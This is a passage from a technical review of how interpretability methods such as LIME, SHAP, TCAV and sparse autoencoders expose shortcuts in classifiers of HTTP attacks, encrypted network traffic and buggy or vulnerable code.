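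The evidence on "php" is weaker. In a code-execution sample, LIME attributed the prediction almost entirely to this word. Harmless requests often contain it too, which is a good reason for suspicion if the classifier receives all of a site's traffic. If another filter passes on only suspicious requests, the concern is instead whether other attacks on PHP sites get the code-execution label. One could test this by changing the path of an XSS request from `/search` to `/search.php` and checking whether the label changes.

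Marmello also averaged each word's LIME and SHAP scores over the written requests. "filename" had the highest average LIME score for directory traversal, 0.46, so its influence wasn't limited to one request. For code execution, "php" wasn't in the top three with either method, and LIME ranked "module", "debug" and "echo" highest.

The averages for the five large classes were much higher than those for the language classifier. LIME's highest score for a programming language was 0.24, but "27whoami" reached 0.84 for injection. Marmello attributes the informative words mainly to his small and uneven test set. Another possible reason is that an attack is often contained in one short string, so removing it leaves little evidence, whereas almost every line of a function shows which language it is written in.

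The token "27whoami" appears because LIME splits text at punctuation. Web addresses encode an apostrophe as `%27`, so the "27" stays attached to "whoami", a command that prints the current user's name. LIME can't score `../` for the same reason, but SHAP can, and it ranked `../` second for directory traversal at 0.16, behind "path" at 0.21. The classifier therefore responds to the actual sign of this attack as well as to parameter names.

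Some of the influential words may come from the way language models write attacks. LIME's top word for remote file inclusion was "hacker", and its third was "rfi", the abbreviation of the attack's name. A language model inventing a malicious address may well include such hints, but a real attacker has little reason to. Both methods also ranked "alert" first for XSS. Security testers like this JavaScript command because its visible message proves that an injected script runs. An attacker stealing a visitor's login doesn't need the message. If the private data consisted mostly of such test attacks, "alert" would be a shortcut, even though it looks like expert knowledge. To check, one could replace the command in an XSS request with code that sends off the visitor's cookies.

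### TCAV on both classifiers

Marmello applied TCAV to both the language classifier and the HTTP classifier. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues developed the method on image classifiers in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). In those classifiers, a given layer produces the same number of activation values for every image. With text, the number varies with length, but the linear classifier that TCAV uses to find concept directions accepts only a fixed number of inputs.

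*Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors* (Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2022) avoided this problem by using only the CLS activation. Marmello adapted the paper's code but wanted to include all tokens, because CLS alone reveals little about relations between tokens. He tried three ways of equalizing the lengths. "Truncated" cuts every sample to the length of the longest concept example. "Padded" extends every sample to the model's maximum length with meaningless tokens. "Average" takes the mean of the activations, which removes the effect of position but may blur the concept.

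The concepts for the language classifier were comments, function declarations, and function declarations in single languages, with 300 examples each. The concepts for the HTTP classifier were IP addresses, methods, host names, path traversal and injection, with about 50 examples for the last two. Marmello repeated every test 30 times and computed separate directions for each layer.

TCAV scores, which run from 0 to 1, varied a great deal between repetitions. With "Padded", half of them typically lay within 0.25 of the median, and with "Average" the spread was about twice as large. Declarations in PHP scored close to 1 for the PHP label in every run and at every layer, and comments tended to score higher for Python with two of the three strategies. But on the HTTP classifier, even path traversal had no clear influence on the directory-traversal label.

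Marmello then used a t-test to compare each concept with a random baseline. The threshold is p < 0.0001 in the main text of his thesis but 0.001 in the appendix, which is the value Nejadgholi and colleagues used. *Explaining Explainability (2024)* uses 0.01. Almost nothing passed the test, and the only exceptions came from "Average", the least stable strategy.

With 30 repetitions and scores this noisy, the stricter threshold is hard to reach. If half the scores lie within 0.25 of the median, their standard deviation is roughly 0.37. A concept's average would then have to differ from the random average by about 0.40 to pass. Nejadgholi and colleagues computed 1,000 directions per concept. At their threshold and with the same noise, a difference of about 0.05 would be enough.

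But noise can't explain why the PHP declarations failed. A concept that scores close to 1 in every run should pass easily against a baseline near 0.5. The random concepts must therefore have scored high for PHP too, which could happen if the directions mostly captured something unrelated to the concept. Padding makes this likely. At RoBERTa's usual limit of 512 tokens, a padded sample has 393,216 activation values, so a linear classifier trained on 300 examples has many ways to separate concept from random text. It could do so by length alone if the concept examples were shorter.

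The few concepts that passed are also weak evidence. *Robust Semantic Interpretability (2021)* reports that TCAV's t-test wrongly accepted every meaningless concept in the paper's experiments, because the test underestimates how much the scores of random directions vary. The paper proposes a permutation test instead, which accepted none of the meaningless concepts. This test shuffles the labels of the concept examples to see what scores occur by chance.

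Marmello checked the surviving concepts by highlighting the tokens with the highest sensitivity, and the tokens didn't match the concepts. At layer 4 of the language classifier, the top tokens for "comment" included a full stop, a closing brace and the word "finalize", none of them in a comment, while "The" inside an actual comment scored below zero. The path-traversal concept didn't respond to a request that clearly contained a path traversal.

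But this check measures the wrong thing. For a token with activation a, a concept direction v and a label score h, he computed

sensitivity = ∇h(a) · v

The sensitivity is the rate at which the label's score would change if the token's activation a moved in the concept's direction v. The dot product a · v is a closer measure of how much of the concept the token already contains. A comment token can match the comment direction closely and still have zero sensitivity if the label doesn't depend on comments. Kim and colleagues checked their directions by ranking images by the similarity between their activations and the direction. Among pictures of stripes, the closest to the concept "CEO" were pinstripes. Ranking tokens the same way would have shown whether the directions had captured comments or path traversal.

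Marmello concludes that TCAV doesn't suit language processing, but other results on text suggest that his adaptation was the problem. Nejadgholi and colleagues also found the results of a trained linear classifier impossible to reproduce, so they replaced it with the average CLS activation of five randomly chosen examples. With this version, a RoBERTa classifier trained on abusive Wikipedia comments had TCAV scores of 0.96 for openly insulting anti-Asian posts and 0.00 for one set of subtler ones. Its F1 scores followed the same pattern, at 0.69 on a dataset of mostly open abuse and 0.27 on one of mostly subtle abuse. Nejadgholi and colleagues used complete posts like the classifier's usual inputs as concept examples, whereas some of Marmello's were fragments as short as the word "GET".

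Scores can also be unstable outside text. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied classifiers of images, tables and text, including a BERT-based one for film reviews. In all of them, the variance of the concept directions fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of random examples, but the variance of the TCAV scores mostly didn't. A TCAV score depends only on whether each input's sensitivity is positive, so it can change when a tiny change in direction flips the sign of a sensitivity near zero. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging over many runs, each with a modest number of random examples.

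### Features of the HTTP classifier

Marmello trained the SAEs on layers 6 to 12, using the same procedure as with the language classifier. The training activations came from the substitute requests, most of which were from CSIC 2010.

In the layer 8 autoencoder with a width of 12,288, feature 9570 had the highest average activation on requests that the classifier labelled XSS, at 0.43. This was about three times the average for the top feature of most other labels. When Marmello displayed the feature's activations on a request, they clearly marked the XSS attack's tokens. This is the most readable feature he reports for either classifier. It shows that the classifier groups these tokens, though LIME and SHAP had already pointed to "alert" and "document" for the same label.

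Most labels had no such feature. Feature 2126 ranked in the top three for eight of the ten predicted classes and first for six. Marmello takes this as a sign that the classifier isn't finding patterns for specific classes, apart from exceptions such as XSS. The averages don't establish this, because the ranking favours broad features here too. Every request contains standard headers, so a feature that fires on them can have a high average for every class.

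The results for two of the ten classes, "Webshell" and "DoS", also come from very few requests. The classifier predicted neither class for any CSIC 2010 request, so these predictions must come from the 258 written requests. None of those has either class as its true label, so these predictions are all errors. "Other" accounts for almost a third of the CSIC 2010 predictions, and its top three features, which each average between 0.27 and 0.30, are not in any other class's top three. Marmello doesn't discuss these features, though reading them might have given a clue to what this unexplained label covers.

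The TF-IDF filters worked less well on HTTP requests than on code. At the class level, only features for overflow attacks scored high, because those requests repeat the same tokens so many times that they outweighed everything else. At the token level, the top 5% of tokens included numbers and hexadecimal strings at every layer examined. Tokens from SQL injections, which hide database commands in the request, appeared consistently from layer 8 on but were absent at layers 6 and 7.

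Marmello suggests that the model may have learned between these layers that SQL tokens are relevant. The pattern recurred across several SAE widths, so it is less likely to be an accident of one SAE. But even when the activations already distinguish SQL from other text, a SQL token can miss the top 5% because its feature is less selective at that layer or because other tokens score higher. Training a linear classifier to recognize SQL tokens from the activations at layers 6, 7 and 8 would show where this information appears. Marmello also says he can't tell from these patterns whether the SQL tokens or the numbers matter for the classification.

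### Removing numbers and SQL tokens

To find out whether these groups matter, Marmello repeated his removal test with two features from the width-3,072 SAE on layer 8. Feature 1315 fires on SQL-injection tokens, and feature 657 had seemed to represent the numbers "01" to "08". He reports that removal had a high impact, but again gives no effect sizes in the text.

The number feature also fires strongly on "boot", "echo" and "src", which Marmello associates with code execution. Deleting the feature's tokens therefore deletes "echo", which LIME had already ranked third for that label with an average score of 0.40. As with "end" and "def" in the language classifier, these words alone could explain the effect. Deleting the numbers and the words separately would show whether they do.

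It is also unclear what the numbers were. They could be parts of encoded characters or come from the addresses and other personal data that customers enter in the CSIC shop. If they came from customer data, the SAE would have found a regularity in the shop's forms that may not have been present in the private training data.

Removing randomly chosen tokens, the baseline in this test, severely disrupted the predictions of "Info-Disclosure", which Marmello describes as a kind of safe zone for the classifier. This may mean that the classifier falls back on this label when it has no strong evidence for another. However, the test counts changed predictions, so a larger class can show more changes without being more sensitive to deletion. If the test used the CSIC 2010 requests and deletion changed 10% of the predictions in every class, about 1,360 "Info-Disclosure" predictions would change, but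 only 67 XSS predictions. The percentage of predictions that changed in each class would be easier to interpret.

### What the substitute data could hide

An SAE learns a direction only if that direction helps reconstruct the activations in the SAE's training data, and these SAEs were not trained on the private requests. Suppose that most worm attacks in the private data went to one server with a distinctive host name. The classifier could then have learned to label requests containing that name as "Worm". CSIC 2010 contains only requests to a Spanish shop, and the language models could not have learned the name, so no SAE feature would represent it and LIME and SHAP could not score it. Patterns like this, which result from how the data was collected, are among the most likely shortcuts and the least likely to appear in substitute data.

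The IP addresses pose the same problem more severely. Every training sample begins with one. If a few machines sent most of the attacks of one type, the classifier could have memorized their addresses, much as classifiers of encrypted traffic can exploit packet headers (the subject of the next section). There are about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so even if all 601,518 training samples had different ones, only three or four of the 25,065 random addresses would match any of them by chance. Marmello also assigned these addresses without regard to attack type, so they don't preserve any link between the two that existed in the training data.

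His TCAV concept "IP" couldn't fill this gap because it represents the presence of an IP address, which all the samples share. The link to look for is between particular addresses and particular labels.

Random addresses would have been useful for a different experiment, in which one puts each of a hundred different addresses in front of the same request and counts how often the label changes. Because the attack stays the same, frequent changes would show that the classifier relies on the address. If the label never changed, the classifier might still recognize a few memorized addresses, and ruling that out would require the training data or at least a list of the addresses in it.

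The owner of the private data could answer several of the open questions without publishing any requests. A table of how often "php", "filename" and "alert" occur under each label would show whether these words predict the label in training. The owner could also run the SAEs on the private requests and report the tokens they reconstruct badly, since the substitute data differ most from the real data at those tokens.

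The experiments support the claim that certain words and groups of tokens influence this classifier, but they don't establish that the groups found with the SAEs are spurious. SQL keywords are a reasonable sign of SQL injection, and the XSS tokens are a reasonable sign of XSS, at least until someone tests them on attacks written differently. The classifier's poor accuracy doesn't show that the groups are spurious either, because rare classes, overlapping labels and unfamiliar test requests could all produce it.

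### Comparing the four techniques

Marmello ranks SAEs as the most effective of the four techniques for producing interpretable results. He considers LIME and SHAP useful for explaining single predictions but not the model's overall behaviour, and he considers TCAV ineffective. He based these judgments on reading the results and didn't score the techniques on a common task. A common task could be to find a known shortcut planted in the training data.

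The ranking depends on his aim of describing a model as a whole. For finding shortcuts, his results on the HTTP classifier favor LIME over the SAEs. The two most suspicious words, "filename" and "php", both came from LIME explanations of single requests, and he confirmed the effect of "filename" by deleting it. The SAEs gave him a clear group of XSS tokens, a group of SQL tokens and a mixed feature that he had first taken for numbers, but none of these is as good a candidate for a shortcut as "filename".

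LIME and SHAP also need far less computation than SAEs. They require no training, and the number of steps in the version of SHAP that Marmello used grows only with the square of the number of tokens. He lists the days of training and the minutes of analysis per feature as the main limitation of SAEs.

The techniques could work together, though he didn't try this. LIME scores words one at a time, so it can flag "filename" but can't show whether the classifier treats "path", "page" and "file" the same way. An analyst could look up the SAE features that fire on "filename" in the misclassified request and read the other tokens that activate them. This would mean checking a few features instead of thousands. The analyst could then replace "filename" with each of those tokens in the same request and see whether the classifier still mislabels it.

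## Shortcuts in encrypted network traffic

When "filename" is among the influential tokens of an HTTP classifier, an analyst can read the request and work out what went wrong. This is harder with encrypted traffic, where the input is a string of bytes that means little to a reader. Network operators classify such traffic to find out which application or website it comes from. The classifier's input is either a single packet (the small block of data that a network delivers as a unit) or the first few packets of a flow (all the traffic of one connection). Each packet has headers, which carry addresses and other delivery information unencrypted. Most packets also have a payload, which the Transport Layer Security protocol (TLS) largely encrypts.

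### What encryption leaves readable

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic*, measured how random the payloads in three datasets are. The bytes had an entropy of at least 7.95 bits, close to the maximum of 8, at which all 256 values are equally common. Within the encrypted parts, knowing one byte revealed almost nothing about the bytes after it. The dependence between bytes came mainly from what TLS leaves readable, such as parts of the opening handshake, in which the two sides agree on how to encrypt.

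They then tested which parts of the payload help a classifier. On CSTNET, a dataset of visits to 120 websites, the classifier reached 90.35% accuracy from the first five packets of each flow with the addresses masked. Shuffling the payload bytes of the last four packets barely changed this (89.04%), but shuffling only the first packet's payload lowered it to 61.14%. Nearly all the useful payload information was therefore in the first packet, which can contain a readable part of the server's handshake.

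Accuracy was still 60.63% when random values replaced every payload byte, although random guessing among 120 websites would be right less than 1% of the time. The remaining accuracy must come from the headers. Some of this is legitimate, since websites differ in how much data they send and packet lengths reflect that. But header fields can also reflect how the traffic was recorded. Researchers often collect labelled traffic by recording one application at a time. The packets with a given label then come from a limited period, and often from a few devices and servers, so anything that identifies the recording session also identifies the label.

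### Addresses, clocks and checksums

Addresses are the most obvious shortcut. Liu and colleagues found many combinations of addresses and ports (the numbers that direct traffic to a program on a computer) that occurred with only one application. Leaving these identifiers in the CSTNET data raised the macro-F1 (class-averaged F1 score) of two pre-trained traffic models, from 60.04% to 85.23% for ET-BERT, a BERT-type model, and from 74.42% to 92.92% for YaTC. A server's address is good evidence of which website the traffic belongs to as long as the site stays on that server, but the address of the computer that recorded the traffic is unrelated to the site.

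Timestamps are a less visible problem. Many packets sent with the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) carry a timestamp, which typically counts from when the sender's computer started. Suppose this clock counts milliseconds and the computer has been running for ten hours. If the user then makes video calls for half an hour and sends email for the next half hour, the timestamps run from 36.0 to 37.8 million during the calls and from 37.8 to 39.6 million during the email, so a single threshold separates the two labels. Of the four bytes that store the timestamp, the second runs from 37 to 64 during the calls and from 64 to 92 during the email, so a classifier can separate the labels almost entirely from that byte. The same rule would not work on another computer or after a restart.

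TCP also numbers the bytes it sends, starting each connection at an arbitrary 32-bit number. The leading digits of this sequence number often stay the same throughout a connection, so they can identify the flow a packet belongs to.

A checksum is a number computed from a packet's contents so that the receiver can detect damage. Many computers leave this computation to the network card, so software that records packets before they reach the card stores an unfinished value. *ShortcutCatcher* (Zhao, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for this reason, all packets of a flow had the same checksum in a dataset of 27 Android apps. The checksum therefore worked as a flow number. Because the collectors had recorded one app after another, these numbers revealed the app.

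### Packets of one flow in training and test data

ET-BERT and similar models adapt BERT's pre-training to network traffic, with reported accuracies of up to 98%. In *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025) re-examined these results and concluded that shortcuts available during fine-tuning had inflated them, and that the models perform poorly without those shortcuts.

A major cause was how researchers had split the data. Assigning packets to training and test sets at random puts packets from the same flow in both. With an 80/20 split, about 80 packets of a 100-packet flow go into the training set and 20 into the test set. The model can then recognise the flow by its sequence numbers or timestamps and repeat the label it learned, without having learned anything about the application. Keeping all of a flow's packets in the same set prevents this.

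Liu and colleagues did keep each flow's packets in the same split, and they masked addresses and ports. ET-BERT then had a macro-F1 of only 11.49% on CSTNET with its encoder frozen, against 60.04% when they fine-tuned the whole network. Pre-training had given it little that helps identify websites, so an SAE trained on ET-BERT before fine-tuning would miss most of what the finished classifier uses. The programming-language classifier is the opposite case, because its encoder was probably never trained on labels.

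The two groups disagree about how much pre-training can achieve. Zhao and colleagues found a useful representation only in Pcap-Encoder, a model they designed to extract information from headers, and they doubted that such a complex model was practical. Liu and colleagues blamed part of ET-BERT's weakness on its tokens, which are overlapping pairs of bytes. The bytes a, b, c, d become the tokens ab, bc and cd, so if pre-training masks bc, the model can still copy both bytes from the neighbouring tokens. A version with the same architecture but one token per byte reached 48.91% when frozen and 86.16% when fine-tuned. The overlap would also spoil a removal test like Marmello's, since deleting the token bc leaves both of its bytes in the input.

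### Ranking fields by their link to the label

One can look for shortcut opportunities in a dataset before training any classifier. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, present a semi-automated method called BiasSeeker. It starts from raw traffic, but it doesn't compare individual bytes. A program called tshark first splits each packet into named input fields, and BiasSeeker then measures how strongly each field X goes with the label Y:

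AMI(X, Y) = (I(X; Y) − E[I]) / (max{H(X), H(Y)} − E[I])

AMI stands for adjusted mutual information. The mutual information I(X; Y) is how much knowing the field reduces uncertainty about the label, H is the entropy, and E[I] is the mutual information expected after shuffling the labels. Subtracting E[I] corrects for the mutual information that fields with many values have by chance. For example, a counter that differs in every packet seems to determine the label completely, but it would also do so for shuffled labels, so its AMI is zero.

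Wang and colleagues applied this to 19 public datasets for identifying VPN traffic, malware and applications. Addresses and ports ranked high in all three tasks. An analyst has to decide which of the top-ranked fields are shortcuts, because a legitimate feature can also have a high AMI. For example, the server name, which some handshakes reveal, may be a fair clue to an application but a poor one to malware, because malware authors can change it.

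For some fields, the researchers also checked whether the pattern holds across networks by comparing the same applications on a stable 100 Mbps network and on a slow one with lost packets. The TCP window size, which is the amount of data a computer is ready to receive, was distributed very differently on the two networks (a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 2.36, against 0.06 for TCP length). A classifier that relies on window size may therefore fail when the connection changes.

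Wang and colleagues altered fields in six of the datasets and tested two classifiers, the pre-trained model NetMamba and a decision tree. Setting addresses and ports to zero lowered the accuracy of both classifiers on all six datasets. NetMamba's accuracy fell from 88.5% to 83.1% on a VPN dataset and from 39.1% to 28.7% on a ransomware dataset. Removing the server name raised accuracy in several cases, such as from 96.2% to 97.8% for NetMamba on traffic from the Surfshark VPN, although Wang and colleagues write that it consistently lowered accuracy.

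Removing sequence and acknowledgment numbers from the Surfshark data lowered NetMamba's accuracy by 10.5 percentage points but the decision tree's by only 1.4. The link between these fields and the labels was the same for both classifiers, so statistics on the data can't show how much a particular classifier relies on a field. The test flows came from the same datasets as the training flows, so a loss of accuracy shows only that the field was useful on those datasets.

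Wang and colleagues argue that any field a model exploits must share information with the label, but a field that is useful only in combination with another may not. Suppose researchers record video calls on one phone in the morning and another in the afternoon, and swap the phones for email. Neither the phone nor the time predicts the label on its own, so each has an AMI near zero, but together they determine it.

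### Removing fields and retraining

ShortcutCatcher looks for fields that help on the training data but hurt under other conditions. It trains a classifier and uses an explanation method to rank the input fields by importance on the training data. For each of the top five, it removes the field, retrains the classifier and measures its accuracy on a small verification dataset from a different setting. It permanently drops the field whose removal gives the highest accuracy, then repeats the process with the remaining fields. It computes the final score on a third dataset, the check set.

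Zhao and colleagues had no recordings from a second network for these tests, so they simulated one. They took flows recorded later than the training data, replaced the IP addresses, shifted the timestamps by random amounts and recomputed the checksums. The table gives the macro-F1 of a random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees) that used only header fields.

| Dataset | Classes | Test data from the training period | Altered later data | Altered later data, after removing fields |
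|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| VPN services | 6 | 53.9% | 11.4% | 36.4% |
| Android apps, recorded a month apart | 27 | 66.5% | 17.3% | 26.5% |
| Android apps, different versions | 25 | 70.5% | 16.6% | 28.5% |
| Websites (CSTNET, single packets) | 120 | 61.4% | 9.5% | 20.5% |

On the websites, the same classifier scored 59.4% on later data with the original addresses and timestamps. Its score therefore fell 2 points because of the passage of time and another 50 because of the simulated change of network. Someone who uses the classifier in only one network, on traffic to servers whose addresses stay the same, may have good reason to keep the address fields.

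Timestamps had a larger effect on the VPN dataset. When Zhao and colleagues randomly split flows from the training period into training and test sets, the forest scored 88.0% on the test set but only 11.0% on later flows with their addresses unchanged. ShortcutCatcher raised the score on later flows to 43.7%. However, the dataset is very small, with only 60 flows in its verification set. A single flow therefore changes the accuracy by 1.7 points, and chance may sometimes determine which field is dropped.

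The researchers conclude that the remaining low scores reflect the true difficulty of the task. That conclusion is too strong for the websites, because the classifier received one packet at a time and no payload. Liu and colleagues reached 86% on the same collection using five packets and the readable part of the handshake. However, they may have left other shortcuts in place, since they report masking only the addresses, ports and protocol.

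Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation is partly circular, since they changed the addresses and timestamps and the method then identified those fields as harmful. Finding the checksums was a real discovery, but the method found them only because the simulation recomputed them. It would have missed a window size typical of the recording phone, which would have stayed the same in all the datasets. The researchers also point out that removing one field at a time can miss fields that form a shortcut only in combination.

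### Finding bytes that matter together

Ponraj, Durairajan and Wang (2025), in *Building Transparency in Deep Learning-Powered Network Traffic Classification*, address combinations with a method called Traffic-Explainer. It leaves the trained classifier unchanged and learns a mask, which is a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that weaken the input bytes. Training adjusts the whole mask at once to minimize

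L = α₁ ReLU(‖M‖₁ − B) + α₂ L_explain

Here L_explain is low when the classifier still gives its original prediction on the masked input. The other term penalizes the mask when its scores M add up to more than a budget B, and α₁ and α₂ weight the two terms. Without the budget, the mask could keep every byte.

Joint training can help when a classifier relies on several bytes together. For example, port 443, the usual port for encrypted websites, is stored as two bytes with the values 1 and 187. If the classifier responds only to the complete number, keeping either byte alone doesn't preserve the prediction, so a method that tests bytes one at a time would discard both. A jointly trained mask can keep both, but it still has one score per byte, so the analyst can't tell from it which bytes belong together.

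Ponraj and colleagues tested the method on four datasets of application traffic. When they kept only the top 5% of bytes, the classifier gave its original prediction for 92.0% to 97.5% of the flows, compared with 68.4% to 94.9% for the bytes that LIME ranked highest. Removing the top 5% changed 71.1% to 86.8% of the predictions, against 21.0% to 69.4% for LIME. (The paper defines this second measure as the share of predictions that stay the same. But removing random bytes scores below 5%, which makes sense only if the measure is the share that change.)

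The gain over LIME is large on three of the four datasets. The comparison with SHAP is uninformative because removing SHAP's top bytes changed no predictions in any dataset, which is worse than choosing bytes at random and suggests a fault in the setup.

The meaning of "5% of bytes" is also unclear. The implementation has 257 mask scores, apparently one for each of the 256 byte values and one for padding. If so, 5% is about 13 byte values, wherever they occur in the flow, and the mask can't distinguish a 50 in a timestamp from a 50 in the encrypted payload. Elsewhere, however, the paper describes important bytes by their position.

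Ponraj and colleagues used a second version of the method to score pairs of bytes by masking the attention between them. Keeping the highest-scoring 5% of pairs preserved 93.7% to 99.0% of the predictions. But on the two datasets of VPN and ordinary traffic, removing the pairs with the highest attention weights changed more predictions than removing the pairs the mask selected.

The researchers also swapped important bytes between flows from different countries. The predictions tended to switch to the other country, even in classifiers that weren't used to choose the bytes. This shows that the classifiers rely on those bytes. They take it as proof that the bytes truly characterize each country's traffic, but classifiers trained on the same recordings can all learn the same shortcut.

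### A sparse autoencoder for phone use

*From Packets to Patterns* (Mahmood, El-Shahawy and colleagues, 2026) appears to be the only published SAE study of encrypted traffic. Mahmood and colleagues wanted to relate patterns of phone use to sleep, stress and loneliness, and did not audit a classifier for shortcuts. They recorded university students' smartphone traffic for seven weeks, and 25 students supplied enough data.

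Their model is a small transformer that takes hourly summaries of traffic as input, not packets. Each summary has eight numbers: the shares of traffic from five categories of service, such as streaming, the overall level of activity, and two numbers for the time of day. The model read 48 hours at a time and learned to reconstruct a masked hour from the others. Each hour takes the place of a token, and its activation has 64 numbers.

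The SAE had 512 features and used the TopK design, with at most 16 features active for each hour. Over the 30,848 hours of data, 337 features fired and the other 175 were dead. Mahmood and colleagues then discarded any feature whose 50 strongest activations came from fewer than 40% of the students, which left 70 features.

To label a feature, they examined the 100 windows that activated it most. They called a category "high" if its average share was more than 1.5 times the overall average and "low" if it was less than 0.7 times. They also recorded the time of day and the dominant services. For example, one feature activated mostly on mornings with Zoom calls, and another on phones left idle between 2 and 4 a.m.

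They checked the labels by changing the features, which Marmello hadn't done. They raised one feature at a time by five standard deviations, decoded the result and had the model reconstruct the hourly summary. Raising a feature labelled "high" for streaming should increase the share of streaming, and every retained feature moved the categories in the direction of its label. This supports the labels but provides no evidence about shortcuts, because no classifier was involved and the hourly summaries contained no addresses, TCP timestamps or checksums.

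The filter across students removes features that fire for only a few people, which helps when looking for general habits. In an audit, the same kind of filter would discard the wrong features, because a shortcut would produce features that fire on only a few recording sessions. The analyst should examine those features first.

### What an SAE audit would have to recover

An SAE trained on a packet classifier would first have to find the addresses, timestamps and checksums that the other methods have already found. A list of top tokens wouldn't reveal them. In the video call example, the byte value 50 indicates a call only in the second byte of the timestamp, so a feature for this shortcut would have to fire on values from 37 to 64 there and nowhere else. The analyst would need to record the byte, input field and recording session for every activation.

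An SAE could add to these methods if its features group bytes that the other methods treat separately. For example, each of the first five packets may carry a timestamp, so ShortcutCatcher has to remove several fields to eliminate the timing information. One SAE feature might fire on all five timestamps. Another might fire only for a particular phone at a particular time of day, a combination that BiasSeeker would miss. Nobody has yet shown that SAEs learn such features from traffic.

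ET-BERT would make a good first test, because Liu and colleagues found that it gains 25 points of macro-F1 on CSTNET from addresses and ports. One could fine-tune it with these fields, train an SAE on its activations and switch off the features that fire on addresses and ports. If macro-F1 stayed near 85%, the features would have missed most of the information the classifier uses from these fields. If it fell towards 60%, the features would account for much of the gain, provided that switching off other, equally active features lowered the score less.

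## Detectors of bugs and vulnerabilities in code

Two research groups have used SAEs to build a classifier instead of examining one. They run program functions through a general language model that wasn't trained to find bugs, and use the resulting SAE features as the inputs to a new, small classifier. Marmello could read the tokens behind his features but couldn't show that the programming-language classifier relied on them. A classifier built on SAE features must rely on some of them, because it has no other inputs. It is still unclear what in the code makes those features fire, and whether that has anything to do with bugs.

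### Bugs in Java functions

Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, used two language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B, without changing either. They used SAEs that other researchers had trained on these models, with 24,576 features per layer for GPT-2 Small and 16,384 for Gemma 2B. Each pair in their data consists of a buggy Java function and its patched version.

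To choose features, they computed how much each feature j differs between the two versions, averaged over the p pairs in the training data:

Δⱼ = (1/p) Σ |SAE(buggyᵢ)ⱼ − SAE(patchedᵢ)ⱼ|

They kept the K features with the largest Δ and trained a random forest on them. The forest labeled each function without using the other version as input. They repeated this for every layer of both models and for several values of K.

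Melo and colleagues say the selected features vary consistently between buggy and patched code, but the absolute value in the formula removes the direction of the change. Suppose feature A is higher by 1 in every patched function, while feature B is higher by 2 in half of the patched functions and lower by 2 in the other half. B ranks first, with a Δ of 2 against A's 1, although its changes don't indicate which version has the bug. The ranking therefore finds features that are sensitive to edits, and while the random forest can ignore the useless ones, a small K may already have excluded features like A.

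They split each dataset at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.

| Dataset | Origin of the bugs | Pairs | Reported F1 | Model |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| GitBug-Java | 55 open-source repositories, 2023 | 90 | 0.89 | Gemma 2B |
| Defects4J | 17 open-source projects | 488 | 0.76 | GPT-2 Small |
| HumanEval | inserted artificially | 162 | 0.67 | Gemma 2B |

For comparison, they fine-tuned three BERT-type encoders (GraphCodeBERT and two sizes of ModernBERT) and trained simpler classifiers on token TF-IDF scores. They report that the forests trained on Gemma 2B's features beat these baselines on all three datasets.

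The HumanEval result is weak in absolute terms. Half of the functions are buggy, so a classifier that always answers "buggy" gets an F1 of 0.67 (precision 0.5, recall 1). The 0.89 on GitBug-Java is well above that, but the test set is 20% of 90 pairs, or only 36 functions. Finding 16 of 18 bugs with two false alarms would give an F1 of 0.89, and one more missed bug would lower it to 0.86. The paper doesn't state which data the researchers used to choose the layer and K. If they picked the best of many combinations on the test functions, part of the score is luck. Fine-tuning the encoders was also hard, since it meant adjusting more than a hundred million parameters on about 144 functions.

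The pairs largely prevent the features from reflecting a project's style, because every project contributes as many buggy functions as patched ones, so recognising the project doesn't help by itself. Recognising the project can still help when combined with another cue, for example if one project usually fixes bugs by calling its own checking routine. Melo and colleagues didn't hold out whole projects, and Defects4J has about 29 pairs per project, so a random split puts most projects in both the training and the test data.

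They also tested the forests on datasets other than the training one, mostly from other projects. GPT-2 Small's features lost more F1 than the fine-tuned encoders when transferred to HumanEval, and a comparable amount otherwise. But they measured the loss as a percentage of the F1 on the original dataset, and a classifier that labels everything buggy would transfer without any loss. The F1 on the new datasets would have to be clearly above 0.67, which such a classifier gets when half the examples are buggy, to show that the features capture something general about bugs.

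The pairs don't control for cues in the edits themselves. Many fixes add a check that a variable isn't null (empty) before using it. A feature that fires on `null` would then be higher in patched code, as would any feature that grows with function length. Melo and colleagues don't explain how they combined the activations of a function's tokens into one vector. If they summed them, most features would grow with length.

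They inspected two features, each on a single example. Feature 6111 of GPT-2 Small fires around the places where a function assembles a database address from several strings. The buggy version adds a slash even when no database name follows. The patched version assembles the address in nearly the same way, but with two `url +=` statements instead of three. A feature that fires on `+=` would therefore activate differently on the two versions and could pass the selection without representing anything about a misplaced slash. The other feature, from Gemma 2B's layer 0, fires on tokens in a condition that chooses between quotation marks, and conditions are just as common in correct code. Finding out what either feature represents would require reading its strongest activations across many functions, including correct ones.

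Melo and colleagues warn that their features may reflect superficial patterns such as token statistics. They cite a finding that SAEs trained on randomly initialised transformers can produce features that look about as interpretable as those of trained models.

### SAGE and the "submerged" signal

In *SAGE*, Shan, Qian and colleagues (2026) look for vulnerabilities, bugs that an attacker can exploit. They argue that language models represent signs of a vulnerability, but only weakly compared with everything else they represent about a function, such as its syntax and purpose. They call this signal submersion. At each layer, they compute the average activation s over all functions and the difference v between the averages for vulnerable and safe functions. In the deeper layers, v is less than 5% as long as s.

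This ratio doesn't show that the signal is hard to read. Suppose one neuron averages 100 for safe functions and 102 for vulnerable ones, and individual functions deviate from their class average by only about 0.1. The ratio is then 2%, but a threshold at 101 separates the two classes perfectly. The ratio is low because the part that all functions share makes s long, and a classifier can subtract that part. Shan and colleagues' second measure, the signal-to-noise ratio, is better evidence. It divides the squared distance between the class averages along v by the spread within the classes. It peaks in the middle layers and falls towards the end, so the last layer may indeed be a poor place to look.

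SAGE therefore trains an SAE at each layer separately and keeps the language model frozen. It uses a JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own learned threshold θᵢ:

fᵢ = uᵢ if uᵢ > θᵢ, otherwise 0

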